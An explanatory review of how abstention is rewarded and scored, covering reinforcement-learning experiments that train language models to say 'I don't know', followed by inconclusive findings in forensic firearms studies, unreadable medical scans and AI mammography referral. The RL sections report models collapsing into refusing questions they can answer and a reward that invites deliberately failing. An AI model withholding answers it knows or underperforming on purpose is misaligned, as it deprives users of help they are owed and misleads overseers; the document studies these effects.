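A model's response to a scoring rule in its prompt also depends on what it learned in training, which can conflict with the rule. In reinforcement learning with checkable answers, a model writes several responses to a question, and a program compares each final answer with the known solution and assigns a reward. Training then makes responses with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely. Developers use this method mainly for mathematics, programming and other tasks where a program can check the result.

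The usual reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for everything else, a symmetric rule with both penalties set to zero. Suppose a model writes eight responses: two right, three wrong and three "I don't know". The average reward is 0.25. The right answers score 0.75 above it, and the wrong answers and abstentions both score 0.25 below it, so the update discourages "I don't know" as much as it discourages a mistake. If each error loses a point instead, the average falls to −0.125 and the abstentions score above it. In general, abstentions score above the average exactly when the share of attempts that are right (40% here) is below the answer threshold, λ/(1 + λ).

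The choice of reward strongly affects the trained model. In an early experiment, *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* trained one copy of Qwen3-14B with the 1-or-0 reward and another with a reward that penalised errors. It then scored both with a rule that penalised errors, at confidence thresholds of 60% and 80%. On trivia questions, the first copy scored −13.3 points per hundred questions and the second scored 3.4. On NQ-Open, another set of factual questions, they scored −34.7 and −3.7.

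That comparison doesn't show whether ordinary reinforcement learning makes a model abstain less than it did before training. Mohamadi and colleagues cite five earlier studies to support the claim that it does. In their own work, a model trained without an error penalty abstained on only 0.08% of maths problems, although its prompt offered "I don't know" as a reply.

In *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) report a control run in which a model quickly stopped refusing. Before training, when it had the option of refusing, the 7-billion-parameter model answered only about half of the questions it was able to answer. They then trained it with a reward that depended only on questions it usually got right. Within ten updates it was answering 93% of the time, and soon afterwards it answered everything. The reward penalised errors, so the run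 isn't a direct test of the 1-or-0 rule, but answering carried little risk of a penalty.

### Reinforced Hesitation

Mohamadi and colleagues changed the reward to 1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −λ for a wrong answer, and called the method Reinforced Hesitation. They first tried it on logic puzzles in which each person either always tells the truth or always lies, and the solver has to work out who is which from the statements of five to seven people. They trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, on 80,000 of these puzzles at each of six values of λ. They prompted the model to say "I don't know" if it wasn't confident, but didn't mention the penalty.

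With no penalty, the model got about 15% of the puzzles wrong and almost never abstained. At penalties from 1 to 5, it abstained on 5–10% of the easy puzzles and 60–95% of the hard ones. Mohamadi and colleagues report that errors fell below 2% at these penalties, although their figures for a penalty of 1 (77.5% right and 19.5% abstentions) leave about 3% wrong. At a penalty of 10, fewer than 1% of responses were wrong. At 20, the model abstained on every puzzle.

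When Mohamadi and colleagues scored the λ = 10 model with a penalty of 20, it averaged 0.56 points per puzzle, because over 99% of its answers were right. The model trained at λ = 20 scored zero, so it did not maximise its reward and was withholding answers that a model of the same size could give reliably.

The λ = 10 model nearly ended up the same way. After about 80 updates it was abstaining on 97% of the easy puzzles, but by update 300 this had fallen to 10%. Mohamadi and colleagues see the recovery as evidence that the model hadn't lost its ability and was learning when to abstain. The result also depended on when they stopped training, because at update 80 the λ = 10 model would have looked much like the λ = 20 model.

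They then trained a larger model, Qwen3.5-4B, on the two hardest levels of MATH, a set of competition problems.

| Training penalty λ | Right | Abstained | Wrong | Accuracy on answered problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.5% | 0.1% | 11.4% | 88.6% |
| 1 | 87.6% | 6.1% | 6.25% | 93.3% |
| 2 | 85.8% | 8.2% | 6.05% | 93.4% |
| 5 | 81.8% | 13.0% | 5.2% | 94.0% |
| 10 | 62.9% | 34.4% | 2.75% | 95.8% |

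Raising λ from 0 to 1 avoided about 5 errors per hundred problems and gave up about 1 right answer. Raising it from 5 to 10 avoided 2.5 errors and gave up 19 right answers. The second increase is worthwhile for someone who really loses 10 points per error, but not for someone who loses 5.

To see what the models were withholding, Mohamadi and colleagues checked the λ = 0 model's accuracy on the problems that each of the other models usually declined. The λ = 0 model was right 34% of the time on the 154 problems that the λ = 1 model usually declined, compared with 88% overall. It was right 75% of the time on the 878 problems that the λ = 10 model usually declined. Abstaining on those 878 problems as a group still scores better than answering, because a penalty of 10 makes answering worthwhile only above 91% confidence. But some individual abstentions were clearly excessive. The λ = 10 model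 abstained 72% of the time on one logic puzzle that the λ = 0 model solved on every attempt.

The same team used medical exam questions to compare stating a penalty in the prompt with training on it. When they changed only the penalty in the prompt, from 1 to 5, a model not yet trained with penalties went from abstaining on 6.6% of questions to 5.9%. Separate copies trained at those two penalties abstained on 46% and 93%. This supports the team's view that training, not the prompt, produces the response to the penalty. A copy trained at λ = 10 abstained on nearly every medical question. This is easier to defend than the constant abstention on the puzzles, because none of the medical models was right more than 87% of the time when it answered.

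An abstention can also become a deferral to another model. Mohamadi and colleagues gave each MATH problem to the λ = 10 model first and, after each abstention, passed it to the model with the next lower penalty. The full chain of five models answered 90.0% of the problems correctly and 10.0% incorrectly, using an average of 1.58 models per problem. Leaving out the λ = 0 model reduced wrong answers to 6.9% of the problems and left 4.6% unanswered.

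Asking the same model again also reduced abstentions. On the logic puzzles, giving the λ = 1 model up to 64 attempts cut them from 19.5% to 0.5% and raised right answers from 77.5% to 92.5%. Errors rose by only about 4 percentage points, so many of the original abstentions were on puzzles that the model could solve.

### One model for several penalties

An operator whose penalty changes would need a different model for each value, so Mohamadi and colleagues tried to train one model for all of them. For each training prompt, they picked a penalty at random from 0, 1, 2, 5 and 10 and stated it in the prompt. The model abstained more as the stated penalty rose, but its abstention rate varied by only 8 percentage points, compared with 34 across the separately trained models. A model trained at a constant penalty of 3.6, the average of the five, did slightly better.

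The reward helps explain why. A model that ignores the penalty stated in the prompt has the same expected reward as if the penalty were always 3.6, so it can earn most of the available reward by learning one moderate level of caution. It gains only a little more by learning to use the stated penalty.

*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* tested whether the reward needs to match the prompt. During training, prompts asked Qwen3-14B for 60%, 75% or 90% confidence. In one version, the penalty for an error depended on the requested confidence, and in a control it stayed the same. Both models were then tested with requests for 65% and 85%, which hadn't appeared in training. Raising the request from 65% to 85% reduced the share of trivia questions answered by 2.0 percentage points in the first version and 2.2 in the control. Both models responded slightly to the prompt, but linking the reward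 to it didn't visibly strengthen the response.

One difficulty is that training compares each reward with the average for that question's responses. Suppose all eight responses to a question are answers, two right and six wrong. At a requested confidence of 60%, a right answer earns 0.4 and a wrong one loses 0.6, for an average of −0.35. At 90%, the rewards are 0.1 and −0.9, for an average of −0.65. In both cases the right answers are 0.75 above the average and the wrong ones 0.25 below it, so the update is identical. The requested confidence affects the update only if some responses are abstentions, so a model that rarely says "I don't know" gets little chance to learn when to say it. The study presents this as a possible difficulty, not a proven cause of its weak results.

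In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon taught the rule with examples instead of rewards. He first estimated how likely OLMo 3 7B was to answer each of 2,276 trivia questions correctly. He then fine-tuned it on examples with stated thresholds of 50% and 90%, in which the response was an answer if the estimate was above the threshold and an abstention if it wasn't.

| Stated threshold | Used in training? | Questions answered |
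|---|---|---|
| 30% | No | 17% |
| 50% | Yes | 31% |
| 60% | No | 4% |
| 75% | No | 1% |
| 90% | Yes | 0% |

The model should have answered more questions at a 30% threshold than at 50%, but it answered about half as many. At 75%, it withheld about 94% of the right answers that Moon's estimates put above the threshold. The examples may partly explain this, since only 3% of those at the 90% threshold contained an answer. The model may have learned to give some answers under one wording and almost none under the other, which would teach it little about the thresholds in between.

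A second version with four training thresholds did better. It answered 64% of the questions at the 30% threshold, 27% at 50% and 5% at 75%. It scored higher than always abstaining at 40% and 60%, two thresholds it hadn't seen, but still did no better than that at 75%. Moon ran this version only once and trained it on 50% more examples, so the improvement may come from the extra training rather than the extra thresholds.

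Neither version stayed cautious when the prompt changed slightly. When Moon added "Keep your reply to a few words" before the question, the first version went from answering 1% of questions at the 75% threshold to answering over 93%, and the second also answered 93%. When he expressed the rule as point penalties, the first version answered 32–42% of the questions and didn't answer fewer as the penalty grew. The same fine-tuning worked better on another model, Qwen2.5-7B. On a scale where an error loses 3 points, its score at the unseen 75% threshold rose from −5.4 to 8.8 per hundred questions, though this was also a single run.

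### A reward that depends on difficulty

TruthRL, a 2025 training method from Zhepei Wei and colleagues, gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. It is the λ = 1 case of Reinforced Hesitation, with an answer threshold of 50%. In *TIAR* (2026), Pan, Zhao and colleagues argue that abstaining should earn more on hard questions than on easy ones. They measure difficulty by p, the share of the model's own attempts at a question that are right, and derive a reward of 1 − 2p for abstaining.

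| Attempts that are right | Average reward for answering | TruthRL's reward for abstaining | Derived reward for abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 25% | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 75% | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 90% | 0.8 | 0 | −0.8 |

Pan and colleagues object that TruthRL uses the same 50% threshold for every question, but their own reward keeps that threshold. If p is the share of attempts that are right, answering earns 2p − 1 on average and abstaining earns 1 − 2p, so answering scores higher exactly when p is above one half. Their reward doubles the gap between answering and abstaining at every level of difficulty, which strengthens the incentive to make the same decision. If 10% of the attempts are right, abstaining is ahead by 1.6 points, compared with 0.8 under TruthRL.

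When Pan and colleagues used this reward directly, accuracy fell by 0.76 percentage points. A higher reward for abstaining on hard questions raises the group's average reward, so a rare right answer stands out less. TIAR therefore first scores each response relative to its group using TruthRL's rewards, then adds 1 − 2p to the scores of the abstentions.

The bonus less than doubles the push toward abstaining, because the method adds it only after dividing each reward's distance from the group average by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. With one right answer, three wrong ones and four abstentions, for example, the gap between abstaining and answering grows from 0.76 to 1.26, an increase of about two-thirds.

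The evidence that this helps is thin. On a broad test of abstention, TIAR had a higher F1 score for its abstentions than the fixed reward on 17 of 31 datasets, about as many as expected by chance. Pan and colleagues trained each version only once, so differences between training runs could explain why accuracy and F1 both collapsed when they cut the bonus to 30% of its size but not when they removed it entirely.

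### Training the model or filtering its answers

An operator can also leave the model unchanged and train a separate filter to decide which answers users see. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* compared four versions of reinforcement learning with two filters. One filter used the probability the original model assigned to its answer being true, adjusted much as Moon did for his external threshold. The other was a copy of the model trained on 8,000 marked answers to tell right answers from wrong ones.

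Scores in the table average the 65% and 85% thresholds. A right answer earns 1 minus the threshold, and an error loses the threshold.

| Method | Trivia questions answered | Errors among answers | Score per 100 trivia questions | Score per 100 NQ-Open questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model, told the threshold | 79.4% | 42.9% | −14.1 | −27.9 |
| Highest-scoring reinforcement learning version | 27.6% | 22.1% | 0.9 | −2.3 |
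| Filter using the model's own probability | 20.2% | 23.0% | 2.4 | −3.1 |
| Learned filter | 30.9% | 14.5% | 4.2 | −1.2 |
| Always abstaining | 0% | none | 0 | 0 |

Reinforcement learning removed most of the untrained model's losses, largely by making it answer far less often. But on trivia, only the learned filter clearly beat the simpler filter, answering more questions with fewer errors. On NQ-Open, every method scored lower than abstaining on every question would have. The study had adjusted the filters' probabilities only on trivia questions, so this is the same problem Moon found when he moved an external threshold from one set of questions to another.

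Differences among the four reinforcement learning versions were too inconsistent to interpret. For example, matching the penalty to the requested confidence raised the trivia score by 5.1 and 7.5 points in two runs and lowered it by 1.9 in the third.

Mohamadi and colleagues got the opposite result on MATH. They compared their models with one trained by Damani and colleagues' method to state its confidence, and kept that model's answers only when its confidence reached the threshold. The two approaches scored about the same at penalties of 0 and 1. At a penalty of 10, the filtered model got 42.7% right and 2.6% wrong, while the model trained at that penalty got 62.9% right and 2.8% wrong, so its score was 18.6 points higher per hundred problems.

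The experiments differ too much to settle which approach is better in general. Each reinforcement learning run in the trivia study used about 12,000 responses, while 150 updates in the MATH experiment used about 300,000. One filter was trained specifically to recognise right answers, while the other relied on a number the model generated about itself. Maths may also suit training better than trivia does, because the steps of a solution can show that the model is stuck, while a false memory may be indistinguishable from a true one.

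### Responses that run out of space

Training needs a limit on how much text a model can write, and a response that reaches the limit is a timeout. The limit for the logic puzzles was 4,096 tokens (words or parts of words). The untrained model reached it on about 90% of the hard puzzles and 25% of the easy ones.

Reinforced Hesitation penalises a cut-off response one and a half times as much as an error. The response loses λ points for having no right answer and another λ/2 for breaking the required format, which makes 15 points at λ = 10. At that setting, if the only risk is running out of space, the model should continue only when its chance of finishing with the right answer is at least 94%, compared with 91% when the only risk is a wrong answer.

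Some of the abstentions on hard puzzles may therefore result from the deadline rather than doubt about the answer. The prompt also told the model to say "I don't know" if it couldn't reach a clear answer within the limit. Mohamadi and colleagues examined 44 abstentions and found that the model mentioned time or effort in 59% of them, as in "This is taking too long", and difficulty in 23%. These statements don't prove why the model abstained, but they fit its incentives. With more space, a model might have answered more of these puzzles at the same error penalty.

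A penalty for timeouts can also produce more answers. Before introducing error penalties on the medical questions, Mohamadi and colleagues briefly trained the model with 1 point for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and −1 for a response in the wrong format, which included responses that were cut off. The share of properly formatted responses rose from 58% to 98%, and accuracy rose from 33% to 48%. They attribute almost all of the improvement to the model finishing its answers in time.

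*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* counts a cut-off response as an error only when the model answers directly. The filters reject cut-off answers, which then score 0 as abstentions, giving the filters a small advantage.

Trainers could instead leave cut-off responses out of the update, which has roughly the same effect as giving them the average reward for the question. On a hard question where the average is −0.5, running out of space would then be better than a wrong answer at −1 but worse than "I don't know" at 0. On an easy question where the average is 0.8, running out of space would be better than abstaining, so the model would have less reason to stop in time.

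### Collapse into constant abstention

Che and colleagues explain how a penalty that is correct in theory can train a model to abstain on questions it could answer. Let a be the probability that the model answers a question, and v the log-odds of answering, ln(a/(1 − a)). Developers often add an anchor, a penalty for moving too far from the original model. If β is the strength of the anchor and v₀ the original log-odds, then the push on v is

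a(1 − a) × [p(1 + λ) − λ − β(v − v₀)].

The bracket contains the expected score from answering and the pull of the anchor. The factor in front is 0.25 when the model answers half the time, but only about 0.001 when it answers once in a thousand times. A model that almost never answers therefore gets almost no signal that answering would raise its score, and the same factor shrinks the anchor's pull, which should bring the model back.

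This matters because most of what the model learns from one question also affects how it handles others. If it learned a separate setting for each question, it would keep answering those it knew. Suppose it has a 90% chance of being right on half of its questions and 20% on the rest, and λ is 4.5. Answering gains an average of 0.45 points per question on the first half and loses 3.4 on the second. The early updates therefore mostly discourage answering, and because the settings are shared, the model also becomes less likely to answer the questions it knows. At λ = 1, answering everything gains 0.1 points per question on average, and the collapse doesn't happen.

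The average reward can hide this problem. It starts out negative and climbs towards zero as the model stops answering, so a developer who watches only the reward sees steady improvement.

Che and colleagues produced the collapse in a model with 1.5 billion parameters by training it on a mixture of questions it usually got right and questions it usually got wrong. They tested it on 500 other questions that it usually got right. Within ten updates, the median probability of answering fell from nearly 100% to below 1%. When they forced the model to answer, it was still right 94–97% of the time. All three runs gave the same result. When they removed the rewards from the questions the model usually got wrong and left everything else the same, the median stayed at 100%.

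The 7-billion-parameter model also collapsed within ten updates. It then answered about one time in 10,000 for roughly 6,000 updates before it recovered. The recovery was uneven, and the median probability of answering was 100% but the average was 65%. This was a single run, but it shows that a model can give almost no answers for far longer than the 312 updates in the logic-puzzle experiment.

The theory may explain the puzzle results. A model that answered every puzzle and got 84% right, as the λ = 0 model did, would on average gain slightly at λ = 5, lose 0.76 points per puzzle at λ = 10 and lose 2.36 at λ = 20. Abstention spiked temporarily at λ = 10 and permanently at λ = 20. However, Mohamadi and colleagues didn't test this explanation, and an average loss doesn't always lead a model to abstain on every question. On the medical questions, where the λ = 0 model was right only half the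 time, the models trained at λ = 2 and λ = 5 still answered 21% and 7% of the questions.

Some training methods also change the penalty without the developer noticing. GRPO, the method behind TruthRL and TIAR, divides each reward's distance from the group average by the group's standard deviation. Suppose seven of eight responses abstain and one is wrong. The average is −λ/8 and the standard deviation is λ√7/8, so the wrong answer's normalized reward is −√7, or about −2.6, for any λ. A lone right answer gets +√7. When only one response in a group gives an answer, an error therefore counts as much as a right answer, as if λ were 1. A developer who sets λ = 4.5 and expects a threshold of 82% gets 50% in these groups. TruthRL and TIAR already use λ = 1, so the division doesn't alter their threshold. The puzzle experiment used a variant of GRPO that leaves out the division.

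DAPO, another training method, discards any group whose responses all earned the same reward and samples new responses, but Che and colleagues show that this doesn't change the expected drift towards abstention per generated response.

Che and colleagues propose removing abstention from training. The model answers every question and reports its confidence, and the operator applies the threshold afterwards. The reward has the same two parts as in Damani and colleagues' method, credit for a right answer and a squared penalty on the stated confidence. With the squared penalty alone, a model with a 30% chance of being right loses 0.21 points on average by reporting 30%, but nothing if it gives an answer it knows to be wrong and reports 0%. Che and colleagues prove that weighting the credit for a right answer above 1 removes this incentive to fail on purpose.

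With this reward, the smaller model's accuracy on the training mixture rose from 43% to 69%, and the share of questions on which its confidence passed the threshold rose from 47% to about 80%. The larger model reached 94% accuracy and passed the threshold on 98% of the questions, again in a single run. Che and colleagues read the confidence from the model's internal state with a small additional program, so they haven't shown that a model can learn to state it reliably in words. They also demonstrated the collapse in a narrower setting than the theory covers. They restricted the model's first word to an answer or a refusal and chose a mixture of questions on which answering everything loses points, so we don't yet know how often the collapse occurs in models that can phrase a refusal freely.

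## High-stakes practice: inconclusive findings, unreadable tests and referrals

When a firearms examiner can't tell whether two bullets came from the same gun, a suspect may remain under suspicion. When a heart scan is too blurred to read, the patient may need an invasive test instead. Researchers measuring accuracy have to decide how to count these cases. In one large firearms study, the error rate ranges from about 1% to nearly 50% depending on how they are counted.

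### One firearms study, three error rates

A gun leaves microscopic marks on the bullets and cartridge cases it fires. Examiners compare these marks and report an identification (the same gun fired both items), an elimination (different guns did) or an inconclusive result. Monson, Smith and Peters (2022), in *Accuracy of comparison decisions by forensic firearms examiners*, tested 173 American volunteers for the FBI Laboratory. Each comparison involved one item of unknown origin and two from a known gun. About a third of the comparisons were true matches. They deliberately made the task hard by using steel ammunition, which takes marks poorly, and many guns with parts made one after another, which can leave similar marks.

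The table adds up the results for bullets and cartridge cases, leaving out items that examiners called unsuitable and answers they didn't record clearly.

| | Same gun | Different guns | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 2,825 | 5,677 | 8,502 |
| Right | 2,132 | 2,336 | 4,468 |
| Wrong | 66 | 46 | 112 |
| Inconclusive | 627 | 3,295 | 3,922 |
| Error rate, inconclusives counted as correct | 2.3% | 0.8% | 1.3% |
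| Error rate, inconclusives excluded | 3.0% | 1.9% | 2.4% |
| Error rate, inconclusives counted as errors | 24.5% | 58.9% | 47.4% |

Monson and colleagues calculate their rates the first way, with inconclusives in the total but not among the errors. CSAFE, an American research centre for forensic statistics, reports that most published error rates are calculated this way and calls them misleadingly low. The choice of method also affects which comparisons look harder. Examiners did worse on items from the same gun under the first two methods, and much worse on items from different guns under the third.

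An examiner who wanted the lowest possible error rate would behave differently under each method. If inconclusives count as correct, the answer threshold is 100%, because any doubt makes "inconclusive" the safer report. If they are excluded, the threshold is the examiner's accuracy so far (97.6% for the group as a whole), as it is for pupils whose unreached questions don't count. If they count as errors, an inconclusive is penalised as much as a wrong answer, so the threshold is zero.

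The dispute over how to score inconclusives matters less where examiners give fewer of them. In a study of handwriting comparisons, examiners wrongly attributed two samples to the same writer in 114 of 3,713 decisions, or 3.1%. Kukucka (2022), in *On the (mis)calculation of forensic science error rates*, objects that this rate effectively treats inconclusives as correct, and that excluding them raises it to 3.6%. Counting them as errors would raise it to 17.8%. Hicklin, Eisenhart and colleagues (2022), in *Reply to Kukucka*, answer that they don't count inconclusives as correct when calculating how often examiners were right, and that they had already reported the rate he prefers.

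### Whether an inconclusive is an error

In 2020, Itiel Dror and Nicholas Scurich made the best-known case for counting some inconclusives as errors. Swofford, Lund and colleagues (2024), in *Inconclusive decisions and error rates in forensic science*, summarise their position: "inconclusive" is the right report when evidence is too damaged or faint to support a conclusion, but an error when the evidence contains enough information for one. Dror and Scurich would have a panel of independent experts, or the consensus of a study's participants, decide whether each item contains enough information.

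Under their rule, the error rate in Monson and colleagues' study would be between 1.3% and 47.4%. For example, if a panel decided that a quarter of the inconclusive items contained enough information, the rate would be about 13%.

In Undark's magazine report *Rifling Through the Evidence* (2026), the statistician Maria Cuellar says more bluntly that a student who answered "inconclusive" to her exam questions would get no credit, because the student obviously wouldn't know the answer. But exam questions can normally be answered, while a bullet that hit a wall may carry no usable marks, leaving even a skilled examiner unable to reach a conclusion.

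Hal Arkes and Jonathan Koehler argued in 2021 that an inconclusive finding is neither correct nor incorrect and should not be scored as either. An examiner who reports one claims only that the evidence is insufficient. Knowing which gun fired the bullet can't show whether that claim is true, though it can show that an identification is false.

They also recommend signal detection theory, which treats an examiner's decision as a matter of cutoffs. *How to make better forensic decisions* (Albright, 2022) applies the theory to tests with an inconclusive option. The examiner judges how similar two items are, then reports a match if the similarity is above an upper cutoff, an elimination if it is below a lower one, and "inconclusive" if it is in between. Two examiners who are equally good at telling items apart can therefore have very different error rates if one sets the cutoffs further apart.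 Albright sees this as a reason to distrust validation studies that allow inconclusives, since the hardest comparisons drop out of the accuracy figures.

The practical weakness of Dror and Scurich's proposal is that it relies on a panel's consensus. Monson and colleagues describe a palm-print study in which 45 identifications contradicted a consensus that the prints came from different people, and the consensus was wrong in 36 of those cases. They also cite a study in which 13 firearms examiners agreed unanimously on only 7 of 20 comparisons. Scoring examiners against a consensus could therefore penalize them for correct conclusions that their colleagues missed.

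Dorfman and Valliant (2022), in *Inconclusives, errors, and error rates in forensic firearms analysis*, would prefer to replace the panel with objective measurements and statistical algorithms. Swofford and colleagues say that, until these exist, Dorfman and Valliant want laboratories to use blind tests and treat inconclusives as potential errors.

Swofford and colleagues make the most useful proposal, which is to ask two questions separately. The first is whether the examiner followed the method, and an unjustified inconclusive is a failure to do so. The second is how well the method distinguishes between items from the same gun and items from different guns. The rates of false identifications and false eliminations can't answer this second question, because both are zero for a perfect method and also for a useless one that always reports "inconclusive". Swofford and colleagues therefore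 want studies to publish how often each decision occurs for each kind of comparison.

### An inconclusive is still evidence

The full counts contain information that all three error rates leave out. Examiners in the study by Monson and colleagues could choose between three grades of inconclusive. Grade A means some agreement in the fine marks, but too little for an identification. Grade B means neither agreement nor disagreement, and grade C means some disagreement, but too little for an elimination.

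| Decision | Share of same-gun comparisons | Share of different-gun comparisons | What the decision suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identification | 75.5% | 0.8% | 93 times as common for the same gun |
| Inconclusive A | 10.8% | 7.8% | 1.4 times as common for the same gun |
| Inconclusive B | 9.4% | 26.2% | 2.8 times as common for different guns |
| Inconclusive C | 2.1% | 24.0% | 12 times as common for different guns |
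| Elimination | 2.3% | 41.1% | 18 times as common for different guns |

The last column is a likelihood ratio, which Guyll and colleagues recommend for expressing how strong a decision is as evidence. A C is almost as strong a sign of different guns as an elimination. Of the 1,423 comparisons rated C, 1,365 involved different guns. Examiners who chose C usually had the right answer but didn't report it, so these inconclusives look much more like withholding than ignorance.

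About 7% of the examiners worked under laboratory policies that forbid eliminations based on fine marks. Every comparison in the study used guns of the same make and model, which left only fine marks to distinguish them, so these examiners could not report any eliminations. If they did a typical share of the work, the policy accounts for at most about 400 of the 3,295 inconclusives on different guns. *Treatment of inconclusives in the AFTE range of conclusions* (Hofmann and colleagues, 2020) also reports stark differences in inconclusive rates between regions with different norms for training and reporting. Local rules about what examiners may report therefore probably affect how often they abstain, though examiners in different regions may also differ in other ways.

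These abstentions affect the guilty and the innocent differently. *Validity of forensic cartridge-case comparisons* (Guyll et al., 2023) tested 228 examiners and also found that inconclusives were more common when the items came from different guns, which is when a definite answer would help an innocent suspect. On these figures, an inconclusive report favours the defence, so a court would be wrong to take it to mean "we couldn't rule him out".

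One response is to stop asking examiners for verdicts. *Are Inconclusive Decisions in Forensic Science as Deficient as They Are Said to Be?* describes critics' view that scientists should report how strongly their findings support each possibility and leave the conclusion to others. An examiner would then have no threshold to apply, and would report a C to the court as moderate evidence of different guns.

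### Do examiners hold back more in tests?

A juror who hears that two bullets match mainly wants to know how often such matches are wrong. In Monson and colleagues' study, 46 of 2,178 identifications (2.1%) were false. Scoring inconclusives differently wouldn't change that figure, but it applies to casework only if examiners use the same cutoffs there. If a tenth of the inconclusives on different guns became identifications in real cases, false identifications would rise from 0.8% to 6.6% of different-gun comparisons.

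Examiners surveyed by Scurich, Garrett and Thompson (2022) said they report "inconclusive" in about 20% of casework comparisons. In studies, according to Undark, the rate has exceeded 50%. Much of this gap could come from differences in the comparisons. In Monson and colleagues' study, two-thirds of the pairs came from different guns, and such pairs produce far more inconclusives than pairs from the same gun. If 80% of casework pairs came from the same gun, the study's rates would predict 29% inconclusives with no change in caution. Casework evidence may also be easier to judge. Several examiners told Monson and colleagues that eliminations in the study were difficult because they didn't have the gun and couldn't fire more test shots.

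The Houston Forensic Science Center has better evidence, because it slips mock cases into its examiners' ordinary work. Neuman, Hundl and colleagues (2022), in *Blind testing in firearms*, report on 51 of these cases from 2015 to 2021. The examiners made no false identifications and no false eliminations. They reported "inconclusive" in 225 of the 529 comparisons that had a true answer of match or non-match, or 43%. (The published figure of 40.3% also includes 29 items that examiners correctly set aside as unusable.)

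| Share reported as inconclusive | Same gun | Different guns |
|---|---|---|
| Cartridge cases | 10 of 194 (5%) | 47 of 71 (66%) |
| Bullets | 109 of 192 (57%) | 59 of 72 (82%) |

Bullets touch fewer parts of a gun than cartridge cases do, so they carry fewer marks. The higher rates for bullets suggest that examiners respond to the quality of the evidence. But quality can't easily explain the first row, where examiners almost always recognised a match and usually declined to report a non-match. Neuman and colleagues reply that an elimination requires more proof, because wear, damage or different ammunition can make marks from the same gun look different. Since most examiners didn't know they were taking a test, the imbalance isn't just a reaction to being tested.

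The Houston laboratory counts an inconclusive as satisfactory if it is technically sound, so a cautious examiner isn't penalized in the test. To discourage overuse, the laboratory requires the examiner to explain each inconclusive in the case record and a second examiner to agree with it.

Examiners sometimes recognised the mock cases, and one noticed that a supposedly recent gun smelled too old. The laboratory gave a gift card to anyone who correctly identified a mock case and charged a dollar for a false alarm. In 2025, Scurich, laboratory staff and others compared the recognised cases with the rest. According to Undark, they found that examiners were 43.5% more likely to say "inconclusive" when they knew they were being tested.

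If this is right, published error rates come from examiners who are more reluctant than usual to commit to a conclusion. But examiners were not randomly assigned to know they were being tested. They found out because something about the evidence looked odd, and odd evidence may also be harder to compare. Only three of the 11 examiners recognised tests in each category, bullets and cartridge cases. Other researchers dispute the analysis, and the journal that published it has opened an investigation after complaints. Peter Stout, who heads the laboratory and co-wrote the paper, thinks something does change when people know they are being tested, but he warns that the results may not apply to the roughly 900 examiners nationwide.

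Better treatment of inconclusives would fix only part of the problem with measured error rates, because studies can also lose answers before anyone counts inconclusives. Of the 256 examiners who expressed interest in Monson and colleagues' study, 173 took part. Khan and Carriquiry (2022) argue in *Shining a Light on Forensic Black-Box Studies* that self-selected volunteers and missing responses prevent such studies from establishing an error rate for the profession. In *Methodological Problems in Every Black-Box Study of Forensic Firearm Comparisons*, Cuellar, Vanderplas and colleagues (2024) reviewed all the studies they could find and concluded that the true error rates remain unknown.

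### Unreadable medical tests

Medical researchers must also decide how to count tests that give no usable result. Coronary CT angiography, for example, uses X-rays and injected dye to show whether the heart's arteries are narrowed, but movement or calcium deposits can make the images unreadable. Researchers measure the scan's accuracy by comparing it with invasive angiography, in which a doctor threads a thin tube into the arteries.

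Studies of a scan's accuracy usually summarize their results in a 2×2 table of positive and negative scans against patients with and without the disease, which leaves no place for unreadable scans. According to NEJM Clinician, studies commonly leave these scans out or count them all as positive or all as negative, which can make the scan look more accurate than it is. Shinkins, Thompson and colleagues find in *Diagnostic accuracy studies* that researchers often overlook such results altogether.

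*Use of 3×2 tables with an intention to diagnose approach* (Schuetz, Schlattmann and Dewey, 2012) adds a third row to the usual 2×2 table.

| Scan result | Disease | No disease |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 84 | 8 |
| Unreadable | 14 | 10 |
| Negative | 2 | 82 |

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the disease who test positive, and specificity is the share of patients without it who test negative. Both depend on how the inconclusive results in the middle row are handled.

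| Treatment of unreadable scans | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Excluded | 97.7% | 91.1% |
| All counted as positive | 98% | 82% |
| All counted as negative | 84% | 92% |
| All counted as failures | 84% | 82% |

The intention-to-diagnose approach, in the last line, penalizes unreadable scans symmetrically by counting each one as a missed case if the patient has the disease and as a false alarm if not.

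Schuetz and colleagues applied both methods to 26 published studies with 2,298 patients. Including unreadable scans lowered the pooled sensitivity from 98.2% to 92.7%, so the share of patients with the disease whom the scan missed rose from 1.8% to 7.3%. A positive scan also became weaker evidence of disease. It went from being 9.1 times as common in patients with the disease as in those without it to 4.4 times as common.

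Ma, Suri and Chu (2014) reanalysed these data in *A trivariate meta-analysis of diagnostic studies accounting for prevalence and non-evaluable subjects*. In their simulations, the intention-to-diagnose approach understated both sensitivity and specificity when scans failed for reasons unrelated to what they would have shown. Their model, which doesn't count unreadable scans as mistakes, again gave a sensitivity of about 98%.

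The two results suit different decisions. If their assumption holds, Ma and colleagues' figure is the better guide for a doctor deciding how far to trust a readable scan. A hospital deciding whether to buy the scanner needs to know how often ordering a scan will settle the diagnosis, so its figure has to include the unreadable scans.

Neither figure shows what happens to the patients afterwards. If the hospital sends everyone with an unreadable scan for invasive angiography, doctors in the example miss only the 2 patients whose scans were wrongly negative, rather than 16. This policy requires 24 invasive tests, 10 of them on people without the disease. Counting all unreadable scans as positive comes closest to describing it. If the patients simply went home, counting the scans as negative would be closer.

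Under reporting guidelines, researchers should therefore provide the information needed to do the calculation in more than one way. STARD, a checklist for studies of diagnostic tests, includes an item on how the researchers handled indeterminate results. The EQUATOR Network's *Indeterminate results* explains this item.

### AI systems that refer scans to clinicians

In breast cancer screening, an AI system can use two cutoffs, as the firearms examiner does. It clears a mammogram if its suspicion score is below the lower cutoff, flags it if the score is above the upper one, and refers it to a radiologist if the score is in between. Christian Leibig and colleagues tested this in 2022 on past mammograms from the German screening programme. On its own, their system was less accurate than the average radiologist. When they simulated referral, the system decided 63% of the cases and left the rest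 to radiologists. This raised sensitivity by 2.6 percentage points and specificity by 1 point compared with radiologists alone.

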